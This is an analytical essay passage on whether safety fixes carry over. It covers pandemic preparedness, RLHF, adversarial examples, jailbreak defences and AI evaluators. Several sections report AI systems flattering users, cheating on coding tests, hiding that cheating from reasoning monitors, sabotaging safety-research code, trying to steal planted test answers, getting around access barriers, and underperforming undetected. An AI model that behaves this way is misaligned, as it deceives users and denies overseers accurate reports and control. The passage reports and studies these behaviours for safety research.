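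The relationship between preparedness scores and death rates also depended on the date of the comparison. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared the larger European Union countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect match). The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates. One possible reason is that better-prepared countries vaccinated more of their people in 2021, but a correlation among so few countries can't establish that.

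Not every careful study found that preparedness helped. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022, *The Lancet*) compared 177 countries, adjusting for age and unrecorded infections, and found no meaningful relationship between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Infection rates were lower where people trusted their government and one another.

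The early finding that preparation made things worse probably resulted from how countries counted deaths. Preparation had a modest benefit at best. The Index mostly recorded whether a country had resources such as laboratories, plans and laws, and it did not measure whether leaders would use them or people would cooperate. The United States ranked first but had more than a million Covid-19 deaths by May 2022. Its preparation was much stronger in vaccine development, much of which it paid for, but it was badly prepared to limit the damage before vaccines were ready.

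### What governments kept and what they cut

In May 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services cancelled funding for Moderna to develop vaccines against bird flu and other threats. Undark's *Under Trump, mRNA Skepticism Threatens a Promising Technology* (2026) puts the contract at $766 million. Some reports give nearly $600 million, probably because the government awarded the money in two parts: $176 million in 2024 and $590 million in January 2025.

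In August HHS (2025) announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million at BARDA, its agency for developing vaccines and drugs for emergencies. BARDA would start no new mRNA projects, but a few contracts near completion could continue. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively" against infections such as Covid-19 and flu. The evidence doesn't support that claim as a general judgement on the technology. Protection against catching Covid-19 faded within months, especially as new variants spread, but protection against severe illness lasted longer, and Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine outperformed an ordinary one.

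The August cut may be smaller than the number of projects suggests, because some had apparently ended already or did not involve mRNA, according to Science News' *mRNA vaccines hold promise for many diseases*. HHS said its other uses of mRNA were unaffected, but Live Science found that NIH had ended grants for mRNA treatments for cancer, Alzheimer's disease and HIV.

In January 2026 Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, said the company did not plan to invest in new late-stage vaccine trials because of growing opposition from American officials. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international partnership that funds vaccines, gave Moderna $54 million to continue developing its bird flu vaccine, a small fraction of the cancelled contract. The US Food and Drug Administration first refused to review Moderna's flu vaccine, then reversed that decision and approved it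 in August 2026.

The United States still does some work to prepare for unknown viruses. That same month BARDA expanded a prize for antiviral drugs to $150 million, according to ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026). Nine teams will each receive $2.5 million to look for drugs that work against several viruses in the same family, including the one that contains dengue and Zika. This is close to Graham's idea, applied to drugs instead of vaccines.

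Public health departments have also lost money. *Experts Sound the Alarm* (Abramsky, 2026) cites an estimate that American states and local communities have lost $11.4 billion in pandemic response funds since January 2025. Much of this was temporary Covid-19 money that would have run out eventually, so the figure overstates the cut to permanent preparedness funding.

The scientific papers on mRNA will survive this, and other countries can use them. Experienced teams, factories and trials in progress are easier to lose because they need money every year. The assumption that fixes last can therefore be wrong even when a fix still works, if a new government stops paying for it or, as with some AI rules, withdraws it.

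International rules have developed slowly. WHO member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but without an annex on sharing dangerous viruses and the products that companies make from them. CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* explains that countries cannot sign the agreement until member states adopt the annex, and that the agreement takes effect only after 60 ratifications.

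The annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement covers the kind of sharing that started vaccine development in January 2020, when Chinese researchers put the virus's genome online and companies anywhere could use it without promising anything in return. Rich countries then bought most of the early doses. African countries want a guarantee that those who share a virus will also receive the vaccines. Under their proposal, countries or regions would keep the samples and genetic data, and manufacturers would have to sign a contract with the WHO to gain access (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The European Union has proposed a rival model, which differs on where the data should be held and when a company's obligations should begin (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*).

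Negotiators missed their first deadline for the annex in May 2026 and extended it by a year. After more talks in November, they reaffirmed that they aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). If they meet that deadline, countries will be able to start signing the agreement more than seven years after researchers published the virus's genome.

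## Training AI on human judgements: a method that carried over

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains an AI system on people's judgements of what it does. In 2017 safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to train simulated robots and programs that played old video games. By 2026 developers were using it, or methods descended from it, to train products with more than a billion users. As with the coronavirus spike, researchers took what they had worked out on one problem and used it on another. The method is probably the best evidence from AI itself that fixes can carry over to stronger systems. But a weakness also carried over, because the method rewards whatever looks good to the judge.

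### How the training works

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a number called a reward for each attempt, and adjusts itself to earn more. A game's score can serve as the reward. No formula measures whether an answer is helpful, though, and people can't rate the huge number of attempts that training needs. Researchers get around this by training a second model to predict what people would think:

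1. The system produces two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one.
2. A reward model learns from many such choices to give each answer a score.
3. The system trains against the reward model, which scores new attempts in place of a person.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, turned scores into predictions with a formula much like the one that rates chess players. If the reward model gives answer A the score a and answer B the score b, then

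P(the person prefers A) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, so the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters.

The reward model learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions were:

loss = −ln P(the answer the person actually chose)

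The loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, if the person chooses A, and −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, if the person chooses B. Training changes the model to lower the average loss over all the comparisons, and a surprising choice moves the scores more than an expected one.

Later versions for language models add a penalty in the third step:

reward = score − β × ln(p_new / p_old)

Here p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the system gives this answer before and after the training, and β sets the size of the penalty. If the system has become 20 times as likely to give an answer and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3. The reward model was trained only on answers like those of the original system, so its scores become unreliable when new answers differ too much from those.

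### From simulated robots to written principles

In the 2017 experiments, people watched pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and chose the better behaviour. With 700 choices per task, simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, and with human judges the system never got past the first level of *Q\*bert*. Nobody had a formula for a good backflip, but a one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 choices made in less than an hour.

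The method's weakness was already visible. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In *Pong*, a table-tennis game, one system learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies went on for ever. The researchers prevented this by collecting new comparisons as the behaviour changed. OpenAI's announcement of the work described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the judges.

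Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summary from a model trained on human feedback to the one by the person who wrote the post 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Some of the advantage came from writing longer summaries, but most of it remained after the researchers controlled for length. The larger of their two feedback models, which was not trained on news articles, also summarised them almost as well as a model that was.

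In an earlier project, the hired judges liked summaries that the researchers thought were poor. Stiennon's team therefore gave its judges detailed instructions and regular feedback, and kept checking that they agreed with the researchers. The judges agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another.

In 2022 OpenAI extended the method from one task to almost any written request. Its model GPT-3 had learned to continue a piece of text, which is different from doing what a user asks. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write example answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each request. This was a quick way to collect comparisons, because ranking nine answers gives 36 of them.

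They called the resulting models InstructGPT. People preferred the largest model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and even preferred those of a version less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. On tasks where answers should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The training also made it better at following instructions, including harmful ones. It was less toxic than GPT-3 only when asked to be respectful, and it was more toxic when asked to be toxic.

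Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tried to train a model to refuse harmful requests without any human judgements of harm (*Constitutional AI*, 2022). They wrote 16 principles, then had a model answer harmful requests, criticise each answer using one of the principles and rewrite it. They trained a new model to imitate the rewritten answers. An AI model then compared pairs of answers and chose the less harmful one, and these choices replaced people's in training the reward model. People still judged which answers were more helpful.

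Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than models trained entirely on human feedback, at the same level of helpfulness. It also explained its refusals, where the earlier models had often just said that they couldn't answer. But the comparison was somewhat unfair to the older method. Anthropic had told the crowdworkers to prefer answers that weren't evasive, whereas the older models were trained on data from a time when judges had probably rewarded evasion.

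| Work | What people or AI compared | Who compared | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Clips of robots and games | Contractors and researchers | 700 comparisons per robot task, 5,500 per game |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries | Contractors | About 65,000 comparisons |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Answers to written requests | About 40 contractors | Rankings for 33,000 requests |
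| Bai and colleagues | Answers to harmful and ordinary requests | AI for harm, people for helpfulness | About 183,000 AI and 135,000 human comparisons |

### What developers used in 2026

Researchers have since simplified the method. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists several variants. One of them, direct preference optimisation (2023), keeps the preference formula but adjusts the main model directly, without a separate reward model. Another replaces comparisons with labels that mark each answer as desirable or not.

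Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the model's training data, and Google describes the training data for Gemma 4, a 2026 model, the same way. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 partly on material from users and human trainers. Training from written principles has also lasted. Anthropic still has a constitution for its Claude models, and reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was the first of them to criticise one of the constitution's rules. OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, and teaches models to apply it by working through many examples, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

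These descriptions are too short to show how much of a model's behaviour comes from human comparisons. Developers now also do a lot of reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The 2017 method is now one part of a larger process, but developers still use it after nine years of rapid change in AI.

### Why the method spread

The preference formula stayed the same while the tasks changed from backflips to conversation. Researchers also carried their experience from one project to the next. Christiano worked on the 2017 and 2020 experiments and on InstructGPT. Dario Amodei, who worked on the first two, later co-founded Anthropic and helped develop its written principles. Each project left behind a technique and people who knew how to use it, as the accumulation argument predicts.

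The method also took little computing. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the final training of the largest InstructGPT model used less than 2% of the computing that had gone into GPT-3. They found that the method carried over to requests they had barely trained the model on, such as stories in French and questions about computer code. Customers liked the result. The researchers warned that developers might not adopt a safety technique that made models worse at other things, and they had to adjust their own training to avoid most of that loss in performance.

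Developers have a strong reason to adopt a safety method that improves their product, but many safety methods don't improve it. Users would notice little benefit, for example, from a method that stopped a model from deceiving its developers in rare circumstances. The success of human feedback is therefore good evidence that a safety method can work on much stronger systems, but weaker evidence that developers will adopt the methods that matter most.

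### Rewarding what looks good

A reward model copies its judges imperfectly, and models trained against it learn to exploit its errors. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training models harder and harder against an early reward model. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, until higher scores from the reward model went with summaries that people liked less. Their reward models were also biased towards longer summaries. When a person improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

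Copying the judges more accurately would not solve the whole problem, because the judges have weaknesses of their own. InstructGPT's judges were told to reward humility, and the model learned to hedge. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Bai and colleagues found that too much training on AI judgements produced stock reassurances, such as "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are" at the end of an answer to a question about racial superiority.

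These faults were easy to see and did little harm. A more serious case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, praised bad ideas and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another reward that had been limiting sycophancy. Its standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had both looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. It has since said that it will treat such problems as a reason to delay a release.

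This was close to an ideal failure for the accumulation argument, because many people noticed it, the developer could reverse it, and the company changed its procedures. But users had to notice the flattery across many conversations, since somebody might well rate any single flattering answer highly. They would have had more trouble noticing answers that were wrong in ways they could not check.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied that problem in 2024. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long texts and its solutions to programming problems. Training on human feedback made the answers more convincing but no more correct, though nobody had asked the model to mislead anyone. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by about 24 percentage points on the questions about texts and by about 18 on the programming problems. Experts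 with a whole day would have done better, but most people who use AI are also short of time.

### The charge that training hides faults

Wentworth thinks that training AI on human feedback is worse than an imperfect fix because it can hide problems. In his 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, he compares it to a software executive paying developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some errors but also stop the software from reporting others. The dashboard improves, but customers have as many problems as before, and nobody can fix the unreported errors because nobody sees them.

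Wentworth argues that human feedback works the same way. The training removes faults that judges notice and keeps those they overlook, even if the system is neither clever nor deceptive. He calls the method "uniquely terrible" among alignment proposals because it makes a future disaster more likely to come without warning. In terms of the five assumptions, a fix of this kind would stop later faults from showing early.

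Wentworth considers the objection that real organisations constantly reward people for hiding problems, yet humanity has survived. He replies that the hidden problems often lead to disasters, and that humanity survived them only because twentieth-century technology could hardly have wiped it out.

Two experiments from 2025 support his account of the mechanism. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks, and it learned to cheat by making the tests pass without solving the problem. It often wrote its plan to cheat in its reasoning, the notes such models produce before they answer, and a second model caught the cheating by reading those notes. When the researchers penalised the model for such plans, it cheated less at first. With more training, it continued to cheat but no longer mentioned this in its reasoning.

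Researchers at Anthropic found that a model which had learned to cheat on programming tasks began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging code for safety research. Ordinary training on human feedback made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked on tasks by itself, so tests that only involved talking to it would have missed the problem. The researchers also found that if they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but the other misbehaviour mostly disappeared.

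Christiano defended human feedback in 2023 by arguing that researchers needed to get the simplest method working before they could study better ones, such as having AI systems help people to judge. Ouyang and colleagues had made a similar case for working on current models, from which researchers learn what works and what doesn't. Both defend human feedback as a step towards something better, a view compatible with much of Wentworth's criticism of it as a solution.

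More directly, developers can look for faults using different judges from the ones they used in training. The executive in Wentworth's example could call some customers. The two experiments from 2025 were checks of this kind, and both found the hidden fault.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on very difficult hacking problems. It planted a second copy of the answer in the testing system, where the models had no permission to look. Sol made a serious attempt to steal it 55.4% of the time. Astra never did, and solved 1.3% of the problems honestly. OpenAI's training had penalised cheating on other tasks but had not included exercises built to match this test, so the result is some evidence that Astra learned a general lesson. In another test, which OpenAI wrote after it had finished training Astra, models met a barrier such as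 a message denying them access. Sol tried to get around it 64% of the time and Astra 19%.

At the same time, Astra became harder to monitor. It has more control than Sol over what it writes in its reasoning, and it includes less that would reveal misconduct. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. Anthropic reports a related trend in Claude Sonnet 5, which can apparently distinguish most tests from real use, though so far this has had only modest effects on its behaviour.

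Wentworth's theory predicts the drop in both visible faults and visible reasoning. A model that had really improved would also show fewer faults, and the tests can't fully separate the two explanations. The results on unfamiliar tests favour real improvement, at least for the kinds of cheating that OpenAI looked for. But improvement in one model doesn't guarantee improvement in the next, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra later that month because it fell short in alignment tests.

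Wentworth's charge therefore seems partly right but overstated. Training on human judgements does hide some faults, but developers have found several of them by other means. His argument will get stronger if those methods become less effective as models improve.

Developers can also hide a fault without retraining the model. In 2026, Anthropic found that its model Mythos 5 had got worse in some ways at responding to users who talked about suicide and self-harm. The company largely dealt with this by changing the standing instructions that the model receives in its app, and planned to correct the training in later models. This was a reasonable stopgap, and Anthropic disclosed it, but it treated the symptom first, as MIRI's researchers expected developers to do. The case also shows that a fault can return in a newer model.

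### Whether it will work on stronger systems

So far, training on human feedback has carried over from one AI system to the next while people could still judge much of what the systems did. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that their approach did not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems, whose answers people may be unable to judge.

AI judges are one possible solution. Bai and colleagues found that larger models were better at identifying harmful answers, which suggests that the judges could improve along with the systems they judge. But the researchers say the judge has to keep up with the system it supervises and remain aligned itself. Requiring an aligned judge assumes a solution to part of the problem the method is supposed to solve.

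Shah therefore has good reason to think that success on current systems is little evidence about superhuman ones. He is nevertheless less worried than Wentworth about what flawed rewards lead to. He told 80,000 Hours that developers could quite easily train a model to be deceptive by accident. But training tasks last perhaps a week or a month, so he would expect the model to learn to cheat for a high score within that period. Taking over the world would serve only a much longer-term goal. Shah said he couldn't rule out short-term cheating developing into such a goal, but that people shouldn't expect it by default. This is somewhat less reassuring given the Anthropic experiment, in which cheating on short tasks spread to other kinds of misbehaviour, though not to a long-term plan.

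Fixes may also fail to carry over because the technology changes. In 2018 one AI researcher illustrated this with horses. New York had more than 100,000 of them in the 1890s, and their manure threatened public health. Anyone planning for the city's future would have looked for better ways to remove the manure. Then electric trams and cars replaced the horses, and the dangers of traffic changed completely. Safety researchers might likewise be working on problems specific to the current way of building AI, in which developers train a system towards an objective and then release it.

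The prediction has not come true for human feedback. The method survived the change from game-playing programs to language models, and developers still train their systems with rewards. But the researcher was thinking in decades, so eight years is too short to settle the matter. In the example of horses and cars, better manure removal would have been useless in a city of cars. More worryingly, cars brought a new hazard, leaded exhaust, which nobody could have learned about from horses.

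Advice can go out of date even without such a change. Shah recalled that two or three years earlier, many safety researchers had wanted developers to include more writing about alignment in training data, so that models could help with the research. Now he would rather filter it out, because a model might learn from it to act like a malicious AI or to get around its safeguards. A developer that had bound itself to the old advice would still be adding this writing.

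## Adversarial examples: a large research field with slow progress

Training on human feedback went from simulated robots to chatbots within five years. Researchers have had much less success with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make an AI model get them wrong. They have known about this problem since 2013 and written thousands of papers about it. In a standard test with small images, the best-defended model still misclassifies about a quarter of the altered ones.

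### A change too small to see

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took pictures that an image classifier had labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change to each that would make the classifier give a different label. For every picture and every network they studied, they found a change that was barely visible. One classifier labelled a whole set of altered pictures "ostrich".

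The networks coped much better with random noise than with small changes chosen to mislead them. When the researchers added so much random noise to pictures of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still got 51% right. It got none right when they made changes about a sixteenth as large but chose them to mislead it. The same changes often fooled other networks too, including some trained on different pictures, so the fault was not limited to one model.

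Later researchers set a limit on the size of the change. Let x be the picture as a list of numbers, y its correct label and f the classifier. Then x + δ is an adversarial example if

f(x + δ) ≠ y, and |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here δ is the list of changes, one for each number in the picture, and ε is the largest change allowed. In the most common test ε is 8/255. Each colour value runs from 0 to 255, so an attacker can change it by at most 8, or about 3% of the range. The limit is supposed to guarantee that the correct label stays the same.

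### Training against the worst case

The most successful defence is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on altered pictures until it labels them correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimum–maximum problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

θ stands for the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and L is the loss (how wrong the model's answer is). The maximum is the attacker's part, which is to find the allowed change that makes the model most wrong. The minimum is the developer's part, which is to adjust the model so that even this worst change does little harm. Training alternates between the two.

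The formula covers every change within the limit, including attacks nobody has invented yet. If the loss is small for every such change, no allowed attack can succeed. Nobody can check every change, so Mądry and colleagues used a search that seemed to come close to the worst one. They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. Their model labelled 46% of the altered pictures correctly, whereas an undefended model gets practically none right. They concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach" and invited other researchers to attack their models.

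### Defences that failed on re-examination

In 2018 a leading machine-learning conference accepted nine papers whose defences were supposed to hold even against an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) retested these defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and found that seven of the nine had made adversarial examples harder for the usual tests to find without getting rid of them.

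Under better tests, four of those seven defences left the classifier with 0% accuracy, and two others with 5% and 9%. The seventh left it with 55%, but on handwritten digits, which are much easier to classify. Some inventors had combined their defence with adversarial training, but these figures are for the defence alone. The other two of the nine defences were forms of adversarial training. The method of Mądry and colleagues gave 47% accuracy, about what they had reported, and a variant gave 15% against smaller changes.

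This is close to what Wentworth fears from human feedback, since the fault disappeared from the test results but stayed in the model. In this case, though, other researchers found it within months.

Athalye and colleagues published five warning signs of a defence that only hides adversarial examples, and cautioned that the signs might not catch every case. Some researchers still began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was genuine. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can show none of the signs and still only hide adversarial examples.

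Testing did improve. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gave researchers shared guidance, and inventors began routinely designing attacks specifically against their own defences. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen more published defences whose inventors had tried to do this, and all thirteen defences failed. No single attack would have broken them all. The researchers concluded that such testing can't be automated, because each defence needs an attack carefully tailored to it.

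### The leaderboard

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues counted more than 3,000 papers in the field and observed that it was often unclear which approaches really worked. They set up a public leaderboard that runs the same four attacks on every model. It generally excludes types of defence that tend to confuse the attacks rather than resist them. If somebody finds a stronger attack on a model, the leaderboard lists the lower score.

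The table shows the best new model of each year on CIFAR-10, from a copy of the RobustBench leaderboard made in April 2026.

| Year | Accuracy on altered pictures | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 0.0% | 94.8% |
| 2018 | 44.0% | 87.1% |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 89.7% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 91.1% |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 92.2% |
| 2022 | 65.8% | 91.6% |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 93.3% |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 93.7% |

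Accuracy rose by 22 points in the first two years and by only 8 in the next four. The leaderboard had no model newer than 2024 when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed it in July 2026. Researchers may have moved on to language models, so the lack of newer entries is weak evidence that nothing better is possible. Bunzel gives the record as 75.3%, but that figure comes from the standard attacks alone. A stronger attack reduced the same model's accuracy to 73.1%, which puts it second.

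Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, set that year's record by training on 300 million computer-generated pictures. They also asked people to label altered pictures and estimated human accuracy at about 90%, because roughly 10% of the pictures had changed so much that the original label no longer fitted. The human study was small, but it suggests that the best model is about 16 points less accurate than a person and that 100% is not a realistic target.

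More computing power is unlikely to close that gap. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that existing methods would need about 10³⁰ calculations to reach human accuracy, even with unlimited training images. Their record took a little over 10²¹. Running 10³⁰ calculations would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time.

Defended models also make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Bunzel found that 98 defended models were on average 12 percentage points less accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures than the best undefended model, which gets 99.5% right, and about 8 points less accurate than undefended models of the same or a similar design. With 100 classes instead of ten, the best defended model gets only 42.7% of altered pictures right.

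### Harder problems with language models

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) think the field's prospects have got worse. They argue in *Position* that language models have made the field's problems harder to define, solve and measure. The four researchers are at Anthropic and ETH Zurich, and two of them had worked on the re-tests of 2018 and 2020.

Researchers can agree on what counts as a successful attack on an image classifier, because the change to the image has a size limit and the label is either right or wrong. The corresponding attack on a language model is a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to give harmful help it would normally refuse. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and there is no natural limit on what an attacker may write. Defenders therefore cannot search for the worst case the way adversarial training does for images, and mostly train against attacks they already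 know.

Measurement is less reliable for the same reason. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and a defence that resembles the judge can get a nearly perfect score without being effective. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a second team may not be able to repeat the first team's test.

Rando and colleagues consider several replies. One is that researchers have finally moved from toy problems to real ones, which were always going to be messier. Another is that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial images, because a model should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the context. They answer that the same knowledge can take many forms, so "never" is hard to define or test. A third reply is that newer models are visibly harder to attack. They answer that this is progress against typical attacks, and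 that there has been hardly any against the worst ones.

### Safeguards on deployed models

Since they first made that argument, the evidence of progress has become stronger. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests by government experts. The institute found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested. But finding one for biological misuse requests took its experts 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier.

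*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, reports that the time needed to jailbreak a model rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. Davies attributes such gains to engineering work rather than to more intelligent models, since differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks. Jailbreaks took 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also found that models anyone can download were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

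Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for one kind of safeguard. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a pair of models that check what the user writes and what the main model answers. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples based on written rules about what is allowed, so it can change the rules and retrain them when a new threat appears. A later version evaluates each answer in the context of the conversation, and uses a check that takes little compute to decide which conversations need one that takes more.

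*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) reports that this version needs a fortieth of the computing of the baseline design and refuses only 0.05% of real traffic. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it, and no attack got answers to all eight test questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. That is a good result, though an attack that worked on several of the questions would not have counted as a success.

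In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. The technique weakens Rando and colleagues' claim that the strongest attacks come from human experts rather than automated search.

Whether this is progress depends on what a safeguard is for. Rando and colleagues are right that no tested system is secure against a skilled and patient attacker. But if the aim is to make misuse slow and difficult, a fortyfold increase in six months is substantial, and "hardly any" progress is too pessimistic. Making misuse harder will stop many casual attackers, but it offers much less protection where a single success could be catastrophic.

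### What researchers kept

The field's most lasting product is a set of methods for testing defences honestly. Researchers now expect anyone who proposes a defence to try to break it, they have a public record of which ideas failed, and the leaderboard makes exaggerated results easier to spot. The field also trained people such as Nicholas Carlini, who helped re-test defences in 2018 and 2020 and was working at Anthropic by 2026.

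Adversarial training has also lasted. The model of Mądry and colleagues scores 44% on the leaderboard, slightly below their original 46%, and the 2024 record-holder uses a descendant of their method. However, adversarial training gives only partial protection, and only against a narrow class of changes to the input.

In more than a decade of work, researchers have accumulated the capacity to look for defences and recognise false ones, but they haven't found a general defence. Even that capacity only partly carries over to language models, because the best testing methods depended on having a clear definition of success, and language models have no equivalent.

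### Why progress was slow

One explanation for the slow progress is that researchers don't agree on why adversarial examples exist. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) lists several theories. In one, networks respond to their inputs almost linearly, so thousands of tiny changes add up to a large effect. In another, networks learn patterns that help predict the label but that people can't see, and an attacker changes those patterns. Theorists were still working on the question in papers such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). But the lack of an agreed theory may not fully explain the slow progress, since steamboat mechanics made boilers safer without a correct theory.

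Defences against adversarial examples face people who study each one and adapt to it, a problem the mechanics working on boiler safety did not have. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs to find only one way through, while a defender has to show that there is none. This is probably the main reason so many fixes did not last, but it doesn't explain everything, since adversarial training faced the same opponents and kept most of its measured accuracy.

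Commercial pressure was also weak. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations had heard of adversarial examples but said the subject "looks futuristic" and had no tools for dealing with it. They also had little reason to pay for a defence. Bartoldson and colleagues put the compute needed for each step of adversarial training at nine times that of an ordinary step, and the resulting model makes more mistakes in normal use. Safeguards against biological misuse, where developers did invest, improved quickly, which suggests that money matters. But money alone is unlikely to be enough, since thousands of papers on image classifiers did not produce a general defence.

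Adaptive opponents best explain why so many defences collapsed, and the lack of a theory may explain why the one that survived has improved so slowly. For transformative AI, adaptive opponents are the greater worry. Many faults in AI systems involve no opponent, and developers may be able to fix those permanently, as airlines did with terrain warnings. A misaligned system that looked for gaps in its own safeguards would be an adaptive opponent, possibly a more capable one than the people who have defeated defences so far.

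## AI evaluators and company safety frameworks

Most of the failed defences against adversarial examples looked sound until somebody other than their inventors tested them. Since 2023 several organisations have independently tested whole AI models. The leading developers have also published safety frameworks, policies that say in advance which test results require which safeguards. These organisations and frameworks are the closest AI has to aviation's investigators and certifiers. In September 2026 OpenAI had a near miss, and its response gives some idea of how well a developer learns from one.

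### Who tests the models

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It began as a team at a research centre that Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, and became independent in 2023. Its funding comes from donors, including a philanthropic fund that promised it about $17 million in 2024. It has not charged developers for evaluations, though it has accepted free access to their models. METR mostly studies how well models handle long tasks on their own, because a model would need that ability to evade human control or automate AI research.

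The British government opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute has reported a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Congress allocated up to $10 million for its American counterpart for 2024. Christiano became the American institute's head of AI safety that April, and in August Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it test their models before and after release. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

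Both institutes began without legal power to demand access to a model, so they depended on such agreements. Shah told 80,000 Hours that the institutes had partnerships with almost all the leading companies and understood pretty well what happened inside them.

### How a test result becomes a safeguard

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published shortly before the first international AI safety summit in November 2023, described frameworks in which a developer names risk thresholds in advance, ties particular safeguards to each one, and prepares to pause if the safeguards are not ready. Anthropic had published the first such framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

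The details vary, but the procedure usually runs like this:

1. The developer picks a way that a model could do great harm, such as helping an amateur to make a biological weapon.
2. It describes the ability a model would need for that. This is the threshold.
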